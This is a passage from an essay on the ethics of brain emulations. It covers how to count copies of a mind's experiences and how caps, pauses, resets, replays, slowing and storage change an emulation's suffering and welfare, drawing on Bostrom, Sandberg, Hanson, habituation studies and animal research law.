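Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification, Zuboff. In a later thought experiment, two identical brains lie at opposite ends of an operating table and receive identical inputs while surgeons swap matching parts until all the matter has changed places. You seem to have moved, but there was no moment when you moved, and Zuboff infers that you were in both places all along. Bostrom replies that there were two matching streams of experience throughout, and that it doesn't matter whether we say the brains changed places or only their matter did.

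Bostrom defends using ethical consequences to settle the number of experiences, arguing that the question has little content apart from them. His argument is persuasive at least for practical purposes, since an operator who relied on Unification would have to believe that torturing a copy is harmless if the original is being tortured in the same way.

Bostrom imagines splitting a computer lengthwise to find where one experience becomes two. Engineers insert insulation along the middle of every wire and component, then move the halves apart. He thinks the second experience begins when the insulation goes in, even if no current was crossing the middle before. Until then, if something had blocked the current in one half, it would have flowed around the blockage through the other, so the halves worked as one machine. Afterwards, each half would respond to its own inputs.

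The division can also be partial. If engineers duplicate each logic gate separately and rejoin the outputs immediately, no second experience occurs, because a single gate does too little to support one. As the separate stretches grow larger and last longer, fragments of a second stream of experience begin to appear. This supports the idea that some slices are too short for an experience of their own, though Bostrom is discussing parallel circuits, not interrupted ones.

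Bostrom also considers a computer whose gates give the right output with a certain probability, and supposes that on one run they all happen to get it right. The run contains a full experience if the gates are perfectly reliable, but none if they produce pure noise, since the right sequence then came about by luck. He finds it implausible that experience vanishes suddenly at some exact level of reliability between the two. He concludes that its quantity falls gradually while its quality stays the same, so a run might contain 0.85 of a mind. On this view, a pain whose quantity fell from 1 to 0.3 would feel exactly as bad, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do.

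Schwitzgebel and Nelson (*When Counting Conscious Subjects*, 2025) likewise allow that there could be 7/8 or 1.34 of a conscious subject, or no definite number. They argue that our failure to imagine being such a subject is no evidence that one couldn't exist. Ordinary chips make so few errors that the fraction for an emulation would be very close to 1, so a laboratory could not reduce an emulation's pain much by moving it to slightly less reliable hardware. Hardware unreliable enough to matter would almost always produce a different brain.

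### The Slicing Problem

*The "Slicing Problem" for Computational Theories of Consciousness* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2022) uses a similar division to argue against such theories. It describes a computer that runs on water, where a stream in a pipe stands for 1 and an empty pipe for 0. In one kind of gate, two streams collide and drop into the output pipe, while a single stream shoots past it into a drain. Pressing a button slides a thin sheet through the whole machine, dividing every stream along its length. The result is two complete computers running the same program, and food colouring in one never reaches the other. Pressing the button again merges them.

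On Duplication, the button doubles the number of minds without adding any water, and further sheets could double it again. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call this a "consciousness-multiplying exploit". On Unification, both sides share one experience until something differs between them. If the smallest difference creates a second mind, a trivial change still multiplies consciousness. If the second mind arrives gradually or at some threshold, defenders of Unification have to make sense of fractional minds or explain a sudden jump. Unification also has an ugly ethical consequence. If Alice, Bob and Carol are suffering in slightly different ways, making their states identical might be an improvement, even if the mildest sufferer ends up suffering more, because one pain would replace three.

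They suggest that theories based on physical fields could escape the problem. If the amount of consciousness depends on a field's energy, dividing the field leaves each part with less, and the total doesn't grow. But they grant that a functionalist can accept the exploit, and they warn against relying on any single intuition. One such intuition is that the amount of experience should scale with the amount of matter. The ordinary view that two suffering people are worse than one doesn't depend on it.

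When emulations take turns, the shared processor has to carry out every update separately for each one, whereas the sheet creates a second computation without extra work. By Bostrom's test, ten identical copies that take turns have ten experiences, because changing what one of them sees wouldn't affect the others. The operator could instead compute each update once and write the result to ten memories. There would then be one computation and, on Bostrom's reasoning, one pain instead of ten. But once one copy's virtual world differed from the others', the machine would have to compute that copy's updates separately, and its suffering would count separately again.

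## Short episodes, resets and repeated runs

If computing an update once for ten identical copies reduces suffering, it does so because the machine does less painful processing. An operator can reduce that processing more simply by running less of an emulation's life. A laboratory might promise to run its emulation for only ten simulated minutes at a time. That could mean a cap, after which the emulation never runs again; a pause, after which it continues where it stopped; or a reset, after which it starts again from its first state. The total suffering can differ by a factor of six or more between these arrangements.

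### One hour of pain, divided three ways

Suppose an experiment takes one simulated hour at *s* = 1 and the emulation is in steady pain at five units a minute, or 300 units in all. A cap of ten simulated minutes leaves 50 units and removes the other 250. Six ten-minute episodes separated by exact pauses contain the whole hour and therefore all 300 units, assuming nothing hurts during the pauses. Six ten-minute runs from the same saved state also contain 300 units, but in each one the emulation goes through the same first ten minutes, with no memory of the earlier runs.

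The totals change if the pain isn't steady. Write *A*(*T*) for the suffering in the first *T* simulated minutes of a run. Then

one capped run = *A*(*T*)

*n* episodes joined by pauses = *A*(*nT*)

*n* episodes with resets = *n* × *A*(*T*)

Resets produce less suffering than pauses only if the first episode is milder than the average one. The table compares the steady pain with one that fades as the emulation gets used to it (80, 60, 50, 40, 35 and 35 units in successive ten-minute blocks) and one that builds up (20, 30, 40, 55, 70 and 85 units).

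| Pain | Ten-minute cap | Six episodes with pauses | Six episodes with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50 | 300 | 300 |
| Fading | 80 | 300 | 480 |
| Building up | 20 | 300 | 120 |

Resets are the worst choice when pain fades, because they keep returning the emulation to the start, before it has got used to the pain. If the pain builds up instead, resets more than halve the total pain and spare the emulation the final ten minutes, which are over four times as bad as the first ten.

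A cap has to cover all runs that start from the saved state together. If it limits only the length of each run, an operator can obey it and still reset the emulation a thousand times, which adds up to 50,000 units of the steady pain. Caps and resets both prevent the laboratory from collecting any data about the later part of the hour. Resets therefore suit work that needs many short samples, but not studies of what an hour of pain does to a brain.

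### Why a frozen state brings no relief

A person who takes a break from a painful task recovers because her body keeps working during the break. An emulation does not recover during an exact pause, because nothing in it changes.

A very small model shows the difference. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, simulated a visual cortex of five neurons. Each time a neuron fires, the synapses it drives lose half their strength, then recover with a time constant of one second. Suppose that an operator saves the model just after a full-strength synapse has carried a spike. Its strength is then 50 per cent, and it will still be 50 per cent if the operator restarts the model a year later. If the operator instead lets the model run quietly for one simulated second, the strength rises to

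1 − 0.5 × *e*⁻¹ ≈ 82 per cent

and after five simulated seconds it is above 99 per cent.

Pausing an emulation also preserves whatever its fatigue and fear consist of. If the operator pauses it in the middle of a panic, it resumes in the middle of the panic. To calm it down, the operator has to give it simulated time in calm surroundings, which uses computing time that a pause would save. Ten minutes of work followed by ten minutes of simulated rest therefore affects the emulation differently from ten minutes of work followed by a pause, even if both take twenty minutes of real time.

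### Breaks from an unpleasant noise

Rest can also make the next episode worse. *This simple behavioural trick can help you get more out of life* (Sunstein and Sharot, 2024) describes experiments on this that the psychologists Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis published in 2008. Of 119 people asked whether they would want a break from an irritating noise, 82 said yes, expecting the break to make the noise less upsetting. But among people who listened to the noise, those who had a break suffered more overall. *Commercials make TV more enjoyable*, in Maclean's, reports that the noise came from a vacuum cleaner and that listeners found it worse when it came back.

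Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009), in *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, explain such results by two features of habituation, the weakening of a response to a continuing or repeated stimulus. One is *spontaneous recovery*, in which sensitivity returns while the stimulus is absent. The other is *dishabituation*, in which something new restores the response, even without a long interval.

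Their own experiments concerned pleasures. They showed 87 students an episode of the sitcom *Taxi*, with or without its commercials, and asked them to compare it with a similar show on a scale from −5 to +5. Students rated *Taxi* higher with commercials (0.92 on average) than without (−0.90), although a separate group had predicted the opposite. In a later study, the effect disappeared for people who adapt slowly, and in another it disappeared for videos that people don't tire of. These results support the habituation explanation, so a break should make an unpleasant experience worse only if the person was getting used to it.

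An exact pause triggers neither mechanism, because no simulated time passes in which the emulation's sensitivity could recover and nothing new happens to it. When it resumes, it is as used to a noise as it was before the pause. Ten simulated minutes of silence, by contrast, should affect an emulated brain just as ten minutes of silence affect a living one. Resetting the emulation to a moment before the noise began undoes all its adaptation, and the same effect produces the high total for a fading pain in the table. An operator could avoid this by saving the emulation after it has got used to the noise and resetting it to that state.

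Vacuum cleaner noise is a mild annoyance, and the result may not extend to severe pain, where a break might bring relief that outweighs any loss of adaptation. People also adapt to much worse things, and *Hedonic adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) reviews research on adaptation to imprisonment, bereavement and disability, along with the circumstances that help or hinder it. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that reminders of a death interrupt people's adaptation to it and intensify their grief. An emulation that learns of a death soon after its state is saved would hear the news for the first time in every run from that state.

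### Sixty seconds of cold water, or ninety

An experiment on people suggests that we could not reliably compare schedules by asking the emulation which it would rather repeat. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students put one hand in painfully cold water for a short trial and the other hand for a long trial, in an order that varied between students. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15 °C. Students turned a dial throughout to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14.

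At the 60-second mark, average discomfort was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one. During the long trial's extra half-minute it fell by 2.65, which most students found milder but still distinctly unpleasant. So the long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more. But when the experimenter told the students that they could choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one, including 17 of the 21 whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points. In a replication without the dial, 24 of 37 chose the long trial.

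Most students wrongly remembered the long trial as causing less discomfort overall. On average they correctly judged that it had lasted longer, but this barely affected their choice. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people judge a past episode mainly by its worst moment and its end. In another of their studies, patients rated their pain every minute during colonoscopies (bowel examinations) that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. The length of the procedure had no significant effect on how bad they later said it had been.

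Kahneman and colleagues call the preference for the long trial a mistake. They doubt that anyone with a hand in the water at the 60-second mark would have refused a dry towel. The result still raises a moral problem for doctors, who could sometimes prolong a procedure with milder pain so that the patient remembers it as less bad. Broome (1996) examined this problem in *More pain or less?*, and Perrett (1999) argued in *Preferring more pain to less* that the findings pose no serious ethical dilemma. The case for prolonging the pain depends on the patient having a better memory of the procedure. If the operator resets an emulation afterwards, it keeps no memory of the episode, so prolonging the episode with milder pain would add to its pain without any such benefit.

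An emulation of a human brain would presumably share the human bias. If it has lived through two schedules, its preference is weak evidence of which contained more suffering, and if the operator has reset it, it can't compare them from memory. Its consent also means less than it seems to. If an emulation agrees to a painful trial and the operator then resets it to the moment before it agreed, asking again in the same words and with the same random input will produce the same answer every time, because the same state is responding to the same question. Nothing it learned about the trial in earlier runs can influence that answer. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent doesn't reliably protect even digital minds as capable as a human adult, for instance when someone has engineered the consent.

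### Harms that need time to build up

Resets are most promising for suffering that grows with time. Olsson, Nicol and colleagues argue in *From Unpleasant to Unbearable* that severe suffering in humans and other animals differs in kind from milder pain. It takes over attention, leaves little room for distraction, prevents a normal life, and does damage that remains even if conditions improve. Much of this takes time to develop. In one psychological model, some people with chronic pain can no longer separate their sense of self from the pain. Depression can follow severe pain, stress or social loss.

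Olsson and colleagues also describe an experiment by Harry Harlow, who raised four infant monkeys with warm, cloth-covered substitute mothers. When he chilled the substitutes repeatedly or for long periods, the infants' behavior grew more disturbed. One died within two weeks, and Harlow concluded that the procedure had brought on its death.

If an emulation were reset every ten simulated minutes, pain could not become chronic, and repeated distress could not build into depression. Boredom probably could not build up either, although nobody has tested this. An emulation that sorts photographs for ten minutes between resets never reaches its hundredth hour of sorting. The reset also removes any memory of earlier episodes, so the emulation would not dread the next one unless someone told it what was coming. Resets don't help with a burn, a blow or a moment of terror, which can be intense within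 seconds. They also don't remove chronic pain that is already in the saved state, because each run would start with it.

Forgetting can also do harm. Animals that can end an unpleasant event fare much better than animals that go through the same event, at the same intensity and for the same time, with no control over it. But an animal has to learn that it has control, and if an emulation learns during a run that its stop button works, the reset erases that knowledge. The philosopher Bernard Rollin has argued that most animals suffer more because they can't foresee that a pain will end, which may add panic or despair. An emulation that remembers earlier runs knows that the pain ends, but a reset erases this knowledge too. A considerate operator might therefore save the starting state after a harmless practice session, so that every run begins with this knowledge.

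Restarting could itself be distressing. If the operator restores the virtual surroundings along with the brain, the emulation has no change to notice. But if it restarts in a different room, or finds that the person it was talking to has aged a year, it may be confused or frightened, and it will go through this again after the next reset. No study has measured this distress, but suppose that each start adds *c* units of it. For the pain that builds up, six short runs then contain 120 + 6*c* units and the single hour contains 300 + *c*, so the short runs are better only if *c* is below 36. Shorter episodes lower this limit because they require more restarts.

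Whether a reset also destroys someone is a separate question. The emulation at the end of a run might have wanted to keep its memories of the last ten minutes, including the bad ones.

### Running the same minutes again

The totals above hold only if a repeated pain counts each time it occurs. Bostrom and Shulman list repetition as a separate measure of the quantity of experience, alongside duration and the number of subjects. On their view, a second run doubles the amount of experience, even on the same computer. Bostrom's ethical argument for counting duplicates also applies to repeats.

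An exact repeat is also useless as an experiment. If the starting state, surroundings and random numbers are all the same, the second run will produce the same results as the first, which the laboratory could have recorded. Useful repeats differ in some way, such as in the drug the emulation receives.

Laboratories can therefore avoid a great deal of pain by not computing the shared part more than once. The 50 painkiller trials contain 500 simulated minutes of pain if the laboratory runs them separately. Suppose that the drug arrives eight minutes into each trial. If the operator runs those eight minutes once, saves the state, and starts 50 two-minute runs from there, the total is

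8 + 50 × 2 = 108 minutes

This works whichever kind of time matters, as long as the speed stays the same. But all 50 results depend on one build-up of pain, so the laboratory learns less about how the drugs would work on other occasions.

### Replaying a stored run

If the laboratory has kept a complete record of a painful run, it can load the recorded states into memory again without calculating them. The forum post *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation* asks whether this would hurt anyone. It describes five scenarios:

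- A: Someone tortures a man named John Smith, then restores his brain and body as though nothing had happened.
- B: A computer simulates John's scanned brain through ten seconds of torture, over and over.
- C: The computer stores every step of that simulation on a disk, then loads the steps into memory one after another.
- D: The same as C, but someone has encrypted the steps with a short key and lost it.
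- E: The same as D, but the key is random and as long as the data.

The post treats A as obviously wrong, whether or not John remembers. E only writes random-looking bytes into memory, which can't matter morally. So at least one step from A to E must make a moral difference, but each looks like a technicality. The post also argues the replay isn't far-fetched. At one byte for each of 120 trillion synapses and one step per millisecond, a second of brain activity takes 120 petabytes, so the ten seconds would take 1,200 petabytes.

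The change from D to E does affect the information. With a short key, almost certainly only one key turns the bytes into a working brain, and that brain is in pain. With a random key as long as the data, the same bytes could become any brain, including a happy one, depending on the key. But if suffering stopped at this change, the pain in a machine would depend on the length of a key that nobody has.

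Several replies to the post draw the line between B and C instead, which fits the requirement that earlier states cause later ones. In C, the disk supplies every state, so changing one would not affect later ones.

*Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, published by Gidon, Aru and Larkum in 2022, describes a thought experiment that raises a problem for the view that a replay hurts. Scientists record every neuron in a woman's brain while she sees a green light, then force the same neurons to repeat the activity. If she still sees green during the replay, it is hard to explain why she would stop if the scientists blocked the connections between her neurons or cut out her visual cortex, because the replay already controls the firing. The same reasoning applies to the scattered neurons in Zuboff's thought experiment.

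In their 2025 simulation, the same team found a problem with the opposite answer. The five-neuron cortex responds to a simulated green light, and a device called a voltage clamp replays the recorded response. The clamp compares each neuron's voltage with the recording and injects current only when the two differ. If the team shows the green light again during the replay, the voltages always match the recording, so the clamp injects nothing and the neurons drive one another as usual. But the clamp would have forced the same response even if the light had been red, so it removes every other course the activity could have taken. On many computational views, this changes the computation and might remove the experience. It seems odd that a device could do this without affecting any neuron.

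The result counts against theories on which experience depends on what *would* have happened. It is less of a problem for theories that require only that the states actually cause one another, because they still do under the idle clamp. On these theories, the woman under the idle clamp sees green, and the stored run in C contains no pain.

The boundary is still blurred, as another reply to the forum post shows. A computer could replace part of a brain model with a table that lists the right output for every input. If one table covers the whole brain, using it is much like playing a recording. If each table covers a single logic gate, it has four rows, and a machine that consults such tables billions of times is just an ordinary computer. Tables for single neurons or brain regions fall in between. The commenter suspects that a large table involves experience only when someone creates it, and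 a small one each time the machine uses it, but doesn't claim to know where the change occurs. A laboratory that replays complete recordings probably harms nobody, but one that looks up the behaviour of whole brain regions to save computing time should be less confident of that.

### How animal research law treats duration

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) already requires regulators of animal experiments to consider a procedure's intensity, duration and frequency, along with "cumulative suffering within a procedure". A procedure that causes moderate pain is classed as "moderate" if the pain is brief and "severe" if it is long-lasting. The directive forbids procedures that involve severe pain, suffering or distress only if it is "likely to be long-lasting and cannot be ameliorated". Member states can suspend this ban for exceptional scientific reasons, but none had told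 the European Commission of doing so by July 2019, according to Olsson and colleagues.

Denmark's 1993 law, which inspired the European rule, is stricter. It forbids experiments in which an animal experiences "strong pain, other intense suffering or intense anxiety", and does not mention duration. Danish authorities have used it to reject poison tests that end in the animal's death and experiments that teach animals to be helpless.

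These laws protect living animals, but they suggest two different rules for emulations. Under a rule like the European one, a laboratory could inflict severe pain for ten simulated minutes, reset the emulation, and argue each time that the pain was not long-lasting. A rule like the Danish one would prohibit even the first run. A European-style rule would also have to specify whether "long-lasting" refers to simulated or wall-clock time.

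Olsson and colleagues support an absolute limit on severe suffering, partly because researchers allowed to apply for exceptions will tend to find reasons why their own work deserves one. They also recommend *humane endpoints*, signs of deterioration at which researchers end an experiment before the animal dies. Progress on these endpoints has been slow for many severe diseases. Regulators have usually wanted proof that a new drug prolongs patients' lives, so scientists have assumed that their experiments must show untreated animals dying sooner than treated ones.

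A humane endpoint is a cap that depends on the animal's condition instead of a fixed time, and an emulation could have both kinds of cap. The laboratory would also lose less by stopping an emulation early, because it could save the state at the endpoint and continue later if the missing data proved essential, which is impossible with a dead animal. However, the saved state would still contain all the pain of that moment, so continuing from it would need as much justification as going past the endpoint in the first place.

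European law also bars authorities from allowing an animal to be reused, even in exceptional circumstances, if it has already been through more than one procedure involving severe pain. An animal's history of procedures roughly matches the damage they have left. An emulation reset to a saved state has no such damage, and an inspector who examined it would find a mind that had never been in an experiment. Only the operator's logs would show the other runs, so limiting total suffering would require counting every simulated minute that anyone had run from that saved state, including those that no emulation remembers.

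## What a pause does to the one who is paused

A laboratory that stops an emulation at a humane endpoint still has the saved state and has to decide what to do with it. On most functionalist views, the emulation feels nothing while the state is stored. It can't get bored, feel lonely or dread the next trial, so a pause of any length adds no felt suffering.

Almost everyone thinks that killing people painlessly in their sleep harms them, even though they feel nothing. Whatever makes such a killing bad for the sleeper might also make a pause bad for an emulation. If felt suffering were all that mattered, the killing would be acceptable, and the kindest treatment for any emulation at risk of pain would be to pause it forever.

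### The deprivation account

On the deprivation account, a standard explanation of why death is bad, death harms someone to the extent that it deprives her of good things she would otherwise have had. She doesn't have to notice the loss. The same comparison works for a pause:

harm of a pause = value of the life without the pause − value of the life with it

An hour's pause usually does almost nothing to the emulation. It has as much life ahead of it afterwards as before, and has missed only what happened outside in the meantime. The exception is a run with a fixed end. If the laboratory will shut the emulation down on Friday evening regardless, an emulation paused for an hour on Thursday loses an hour of life at *s* = 1.

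A century-long pause changes what an emulation's life contains, even if it doesn't make that life shorter. A human emulation would wake to find its friends dead and its profession gone. The harm is how much worse its years among strangers are than the years it would have spent with those friends. For someone with few ties and great curiosity about the future, the harm might be small, or the pause might even be a benefit.

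A pause that never ends takes away everything that would have followed, as death does. Most people would think that dying today is about as bad as falling into a coma today and dying twenty years later without waking. The same is true of a paused emulation whose operator keeps the file for twenty years and then loses it. Bradley and Saad suggest that their fictional emulation Emma, if nobody otherwise mistreats her, could lose far more than a human typically loses by dying, because digital hardware might let her live indefinitely. If the life ahead would contain more bad than good, the formula gives a negative number, which means the pause is a benefit.

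Nothing in the saved state shows whether the pause will end. A company might plan to pause an emulation for ten years and go bankrupt in the ninth. It is also unclear whether a saved emulation counts as dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that ordinary usage leaves open whether a temporary end of life is death. It gives the example of a frozen embryo, which lacks *vitality* because its life processes have stopped, but is still *viable* because they could start again, so one could say that it is neither alive nor dead. A saved emulation is in a similar state for as long as the file survives and someone has a machine to run it. On the deprivation account, the label hardly matters, because an emulation that stays viable for ever but never runs loses as much as a deleted one.

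We are not always harmed by what deprives us of things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the reasons to doubt the account, and the weakness matters more for slowing than for pausing. Suppose an operator runs an emulation at *s* = 1 until a fixed shutdown date, on hardware that could have reached *s* = 10. The emulation gets a tenth of the life it could have had, but it seems odd to say that the operator has harmed it. If running at *s* = 1 instead of 10 is no harm, we need a reason why running at 0.1 instead of 1 would be. A defender of the account could compare the actual speed with the one the operator promised, or with the one the emulation based its plans on. Whether slowing counts as a deprivation depends on that choice.

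### Interruptions that people survive

A temporary pause does limited harm only if the same individual comes back afterwards. Sleep is little evidence that this would happen, because a sleeping brain stays electrically active. General anaesthesia removes awareness more thoroughly, but the brain usually stays active then too. The closest medical equivalent to a pause is an operation in which surgeons cool the patient and then stop the blood flow. It is used mainly to repair the aorta, the body's largest artery.

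Surgeons usually cool the body to between 16 and 19 °C for these operations, according to *Cerebral Protection Strategies and Stroke in Surgery*. *Brief review on systematic hypothermia for the protection of central nervous system* reports that electrical activity recorded from the scalp disappears, on average, when the temperature at the back of the nose reaches 17.5 °C. Patients vary widely. At 20 °C, 75 to 88 per cent still show activity, and *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection* cites a study in which eliminating it in more than 95 per cent of patients required cooling to 12.7 °C.

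Even a cooled brain can't go without blood flow for long. *The Role of Deep Hypothermia in Cardiac Surgery* gives a limit of 30 to 40 minutes, after which there is a risk of severe neurological damage. Surgeons use a similar limit for children cooled to 18 °C. Among infants with one type of heart defect, IQ scores fall significantly when blood flow stops for more than 42 minutes, according to *Neurocognitive Monitoring and Care During Pediatric Cardiopulmonary Bypass*. For emergency repairs of a torn aorta, specialists no longer recommend cooling alone, and surgeons keep some blood flowing to the brain.

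The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who advocates preserving brains for later emulation, describes a colder version of the procedure in *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010). He writes that surgeons treating brain aneurysms (bulging arteries that may burst) have cooled patients to about 10 °C and stopped all communication between neurons for up to an hour. He cites hundreds of reports of patients who went on to live high-functioning lives. He thinks they survive because a person consists mainly of memories, skills and habits of perception, which the brain stores in its connections, so awareness can stop and start again without any loss of the person.

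If these patients survive, an emulation should survive an exact pause, which interrupts it less. Cooling wipes out the brain's activity, and the brain has to start up again from its structure, whereas a complete saved state includes even the spikes travelling between neurons. Surgery has time limits because cells are damaged without oxygen. A file needs no oxygen, so a century on a well-maintained disk is no more dangerous than a minute. Bostrom and Shulman go further and hold that a human can survive by having their brain emulated, much like regaining consciousness after a coma.

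*Consciousness, brains and the replica problem* (2007), by contrast, argues from a thought experiment that there is no one-to-one match between a conscious mind and the brain it runs on, so any temporary shutdown of brain activity irreversibly ends the conscious experience. The paper mentions pigs that recovered from clinical brain death under cooling with no detectable impairment. Such recoveries don't refute this claim, because a new consciousness with the old memories would behave exactly as the original would have.

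This argument is hard to use against pauses in particular, because even an ordinary run halts briefly after each update. If every halt ended a consciousness, an emulation updated every 0.1 simulated milliseconds would lose its consciousness ten thousand times in each simulated second, and a deliberate pause would add one more loss. The argument would be a reason not to run emulations on such machines at all.

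### Whether a reset destroys someone

A reset also discards any changes in the emulation since the earlier save. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company that owns Emma regularly erases her memories and returns her to earlier, more productive states. It finds that she does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. It also deletes whole copies of her. Bradley and Saad allow that a person might survive having her memory erased, but argue that the deletions leave nothing of the earlier person, so the company has probably destroyed many people. They call this *wrongful destruction*, since common-sense morality treats destroying a person as a serious wrong without some special justification.

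The company might justify the deletions as self-defence, because a dangerous emulation could cause a catastrophe. Bradley and Saad reply that the company deleted many copies that were too confused to threaten anyone. Deleting a capable but harmless copy is like assassinating an innocent scientist because her abilities could be misused, and the company itself created any danger there is. They think its most promising defence is that the copies' lives were so bad that being destroyed was better for them than living on, but by saying so the company would admit that it had treated them terribly.

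Sandberg, the Oxford researcher who co-wrote the 2008 report on brain emulation, treats such losses as a matter of degree. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says death is usually bad for several connected reasons, including the irreversible end of experience and identity. An emulation could instead have "partial deaths", in which someone destroys it and restores it from a backup without its most recent memories. Losing ten minutes this way resembles the memory gap some people have after a concussion. But Emma's operators may let her run for up to a hundred subjective years before they reset her, and a reset after that long would erase the equivalent of a human lifetime.

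Others do not recognise such degrees. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people for later revival, reports that some supporters of brain emulation regard every new branch as a distinct person from the moment it begins, and ending it as a death. On this view, the painkiller experiment that starts 50 two-minute runs from one saved state would kill 50 people. At the other extreme, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that deleting an emulation is at worst like damaging property if other copies exist, because someone can always restore it.

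Aaronson's comparison is most plausible when the remaining copy is identical to the deleted one and will run in its place. A backup from last year can't restore what the emulation has since learned or whom it has come to love. The survey's strict view has the opposite problem, because it treats losing two minutes as being as bad as losing a century. Sandberg's partial deaths fit ordinary judgements about memory loss better than either. An operator who is unsure can save the final state of each branch before resetting it, so that what might have been destruction is only a pause. Saving a human brain's state takes roughly a petabyte, so the 50 painkiller runs would need about 50 petabytes.

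### What a paused emulation misses

Even if an emulation survives a pause intact, the world changes while it is paused. Slowing has similar effects. At *s* = 0.01, a client waits more than five months for a job that takes an emulation 40 simulated hours. A six-week election campaign lasts about ten hours for the emulation, so it would have only that long to get to know the candidates before choosing one.

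Bradley and Saad include *wrongful disenfranchisement* among their ten charges against Emma's owners. She can't vote, own property or sign contracts, although other people's decisions shape her whole life. But a paused emulation could hold every right a citizen has and still be unable to use any of them, including the right to object to the pause. A slowed emulation could object, but perhaps only after everyone else had decided. On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that faster emulations would tend to win arguments, grow richer and fill the top jobs.

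In a talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg raised the idea of "time-rate rights" for emulations, such as a right to live in real time so that they can deal normally with the rest of society. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Sandberg argues that human rights typically depend on interaction with other people and institutions, so an emulation can enjoy them only if it can interact in real time. He argues that contact with other emulations would not be enough, because events in the physical world affect the virtual one far more than the reverse. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, a summary of Sandberg's work, also raises the question of whether emulations could demand a right to be run from time to time.

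In *Random Rights Are Bad*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that such rights would remove options. He compares them to a law requiring every meal to come with a waiter and a tablecloth, which would close food trucks and leave only expensive restaurants. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so if a law required *s* = 1, an emulation that could have run at *s* = 0.001 would cost about a thousand times as much, and perhaps nobody would create it. Hanson adds that Sandberg's reasoning would also forbid people today from living in remote places.

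Several readers replied that people may choose to live in remote places but nobody should force them to, and that an emulation could likewise waive its right to run at a certain speed. This answers much of Hanson's objection, though a waiver means little if the owner has designed the emulation to agree. Hanson's work also suggests a right that would take less computing. He points out that a slow emulation could talk naturally with faster ones by moving temporarily to faster hardware. If a stored emulation ran at the pace of life for one day a year, it would need about 0.3 per cent of the computing required to run it all year. On that day it could learn what had happened, see people it knew, and say whether it wanted another pause.

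For an emulation in incurable distress, that day might be the worst part of the arrangement. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) raises the question of how to treat emulations of people that turn out badly. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's worry that if doctors may not let a human patient die, operators may not switch off an emulation in the same condition. They could end up with many emulation "patients" that use costly resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. In his talk, he asked whether we should eventually switch such emulations off or store them indefinitely.

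In storage, these emulations can wait for a treatment without pain and without getting worse, which no hospital can offer a human patient. But an operator can make the same offer without intending to look for a treatment. A better scan of the same person wouldn't necessarily help the stored emulation, because it might produce a second, healthier one and leave the first in storage.

### Flies and mice

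Most of these losses require a mind that makes plans and keeps up relationships, so they don't apply to a fly emulation. If a mouse's virtual cage and companions are paused along with it, everything it cares about will still be there when it resumes, even a century later. On the deprivation account, too, such a pause deprives the mouse of little or nothing, provided that it gets the rest of its life afterwards.

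A pause that never ends is more controversial. The philosopher Ruth Cigman argued in 1981 that death is not a misfortune for animals, because they lack the desires that give a person reasons to go on living. Tom Regan replied in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that an animal loses its future satisfactions whether or not it has ever thought about the future. Regan was mainly concerned with mammals, so his argument applies more clearly to the mouse than to the fly.

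Sandberg proposes a "principle of analogy" for virtual animals: assume that an emulation may have the same mental properties as the animal, and treat it accordingly. By this principle, someone who thinks that painlessly killing a laboratory mouse does it no harm should think the same about leaving its emulation on a disk for ever, and Regan's followers should object to both.

### Storage instead of deletion

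An operator who can't afford to keep running an emulation, or doesn't want to, can store it instead of deleting it. Bostrom and Shulman already recommend this for today's most advanced AI systems, so that people in the future could revive them and give them better lives. Ideally, developers would store the full state of each running system when they end it. If that costs too much, they should keep enough information to recompute the state exactly, including the random numbers and everything that users typed, or, if even that is too expensive, enough for a close replica. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that spending about 0.1 per cent of the running budget on storage may be reasonable.

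In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the stored numbers that determine how a model behaves) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Bostrom and Shulman would ideally keep the final state of every run. Anthropic's promise covers less than that, because the weights are only the starting point that all conversations with a model share.

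Storage keeps revival possible but does not guarantee it. Bradley and Saad ask how often a company should make backups and what would stop anyone from eventually destroying them. They also warn that backups at best reduce wrongful destruction by multiplying wrongful creation, since restarting a backup may bring another person into the same bad circumstances. A storage policy therefore needs to specify who pays for storage after the operator is gone and under what conditions anyone may restart the file.

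The other alternative to deletion is to keep the emulation running, but extremely slowly. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains Hanson's argument about how far this saves money. Computing costs fall in proportion to speed, but the computer needs about as much memory to hold a slow mind as a fast one. If *c* is the daily cost of computing at *s* = 1 and *m* is the daily cost of memory, then

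daily cost = *c* × *s* + *m*

The table uses invented prices, with *c* = 1,000 and *m* = 1.

| Speed factor *s* | Cost per calendar day | Cost per simulated day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 1,010 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1,100 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1.1 | 11,000 |
| 0 (stored) | 1 | no simulated time |

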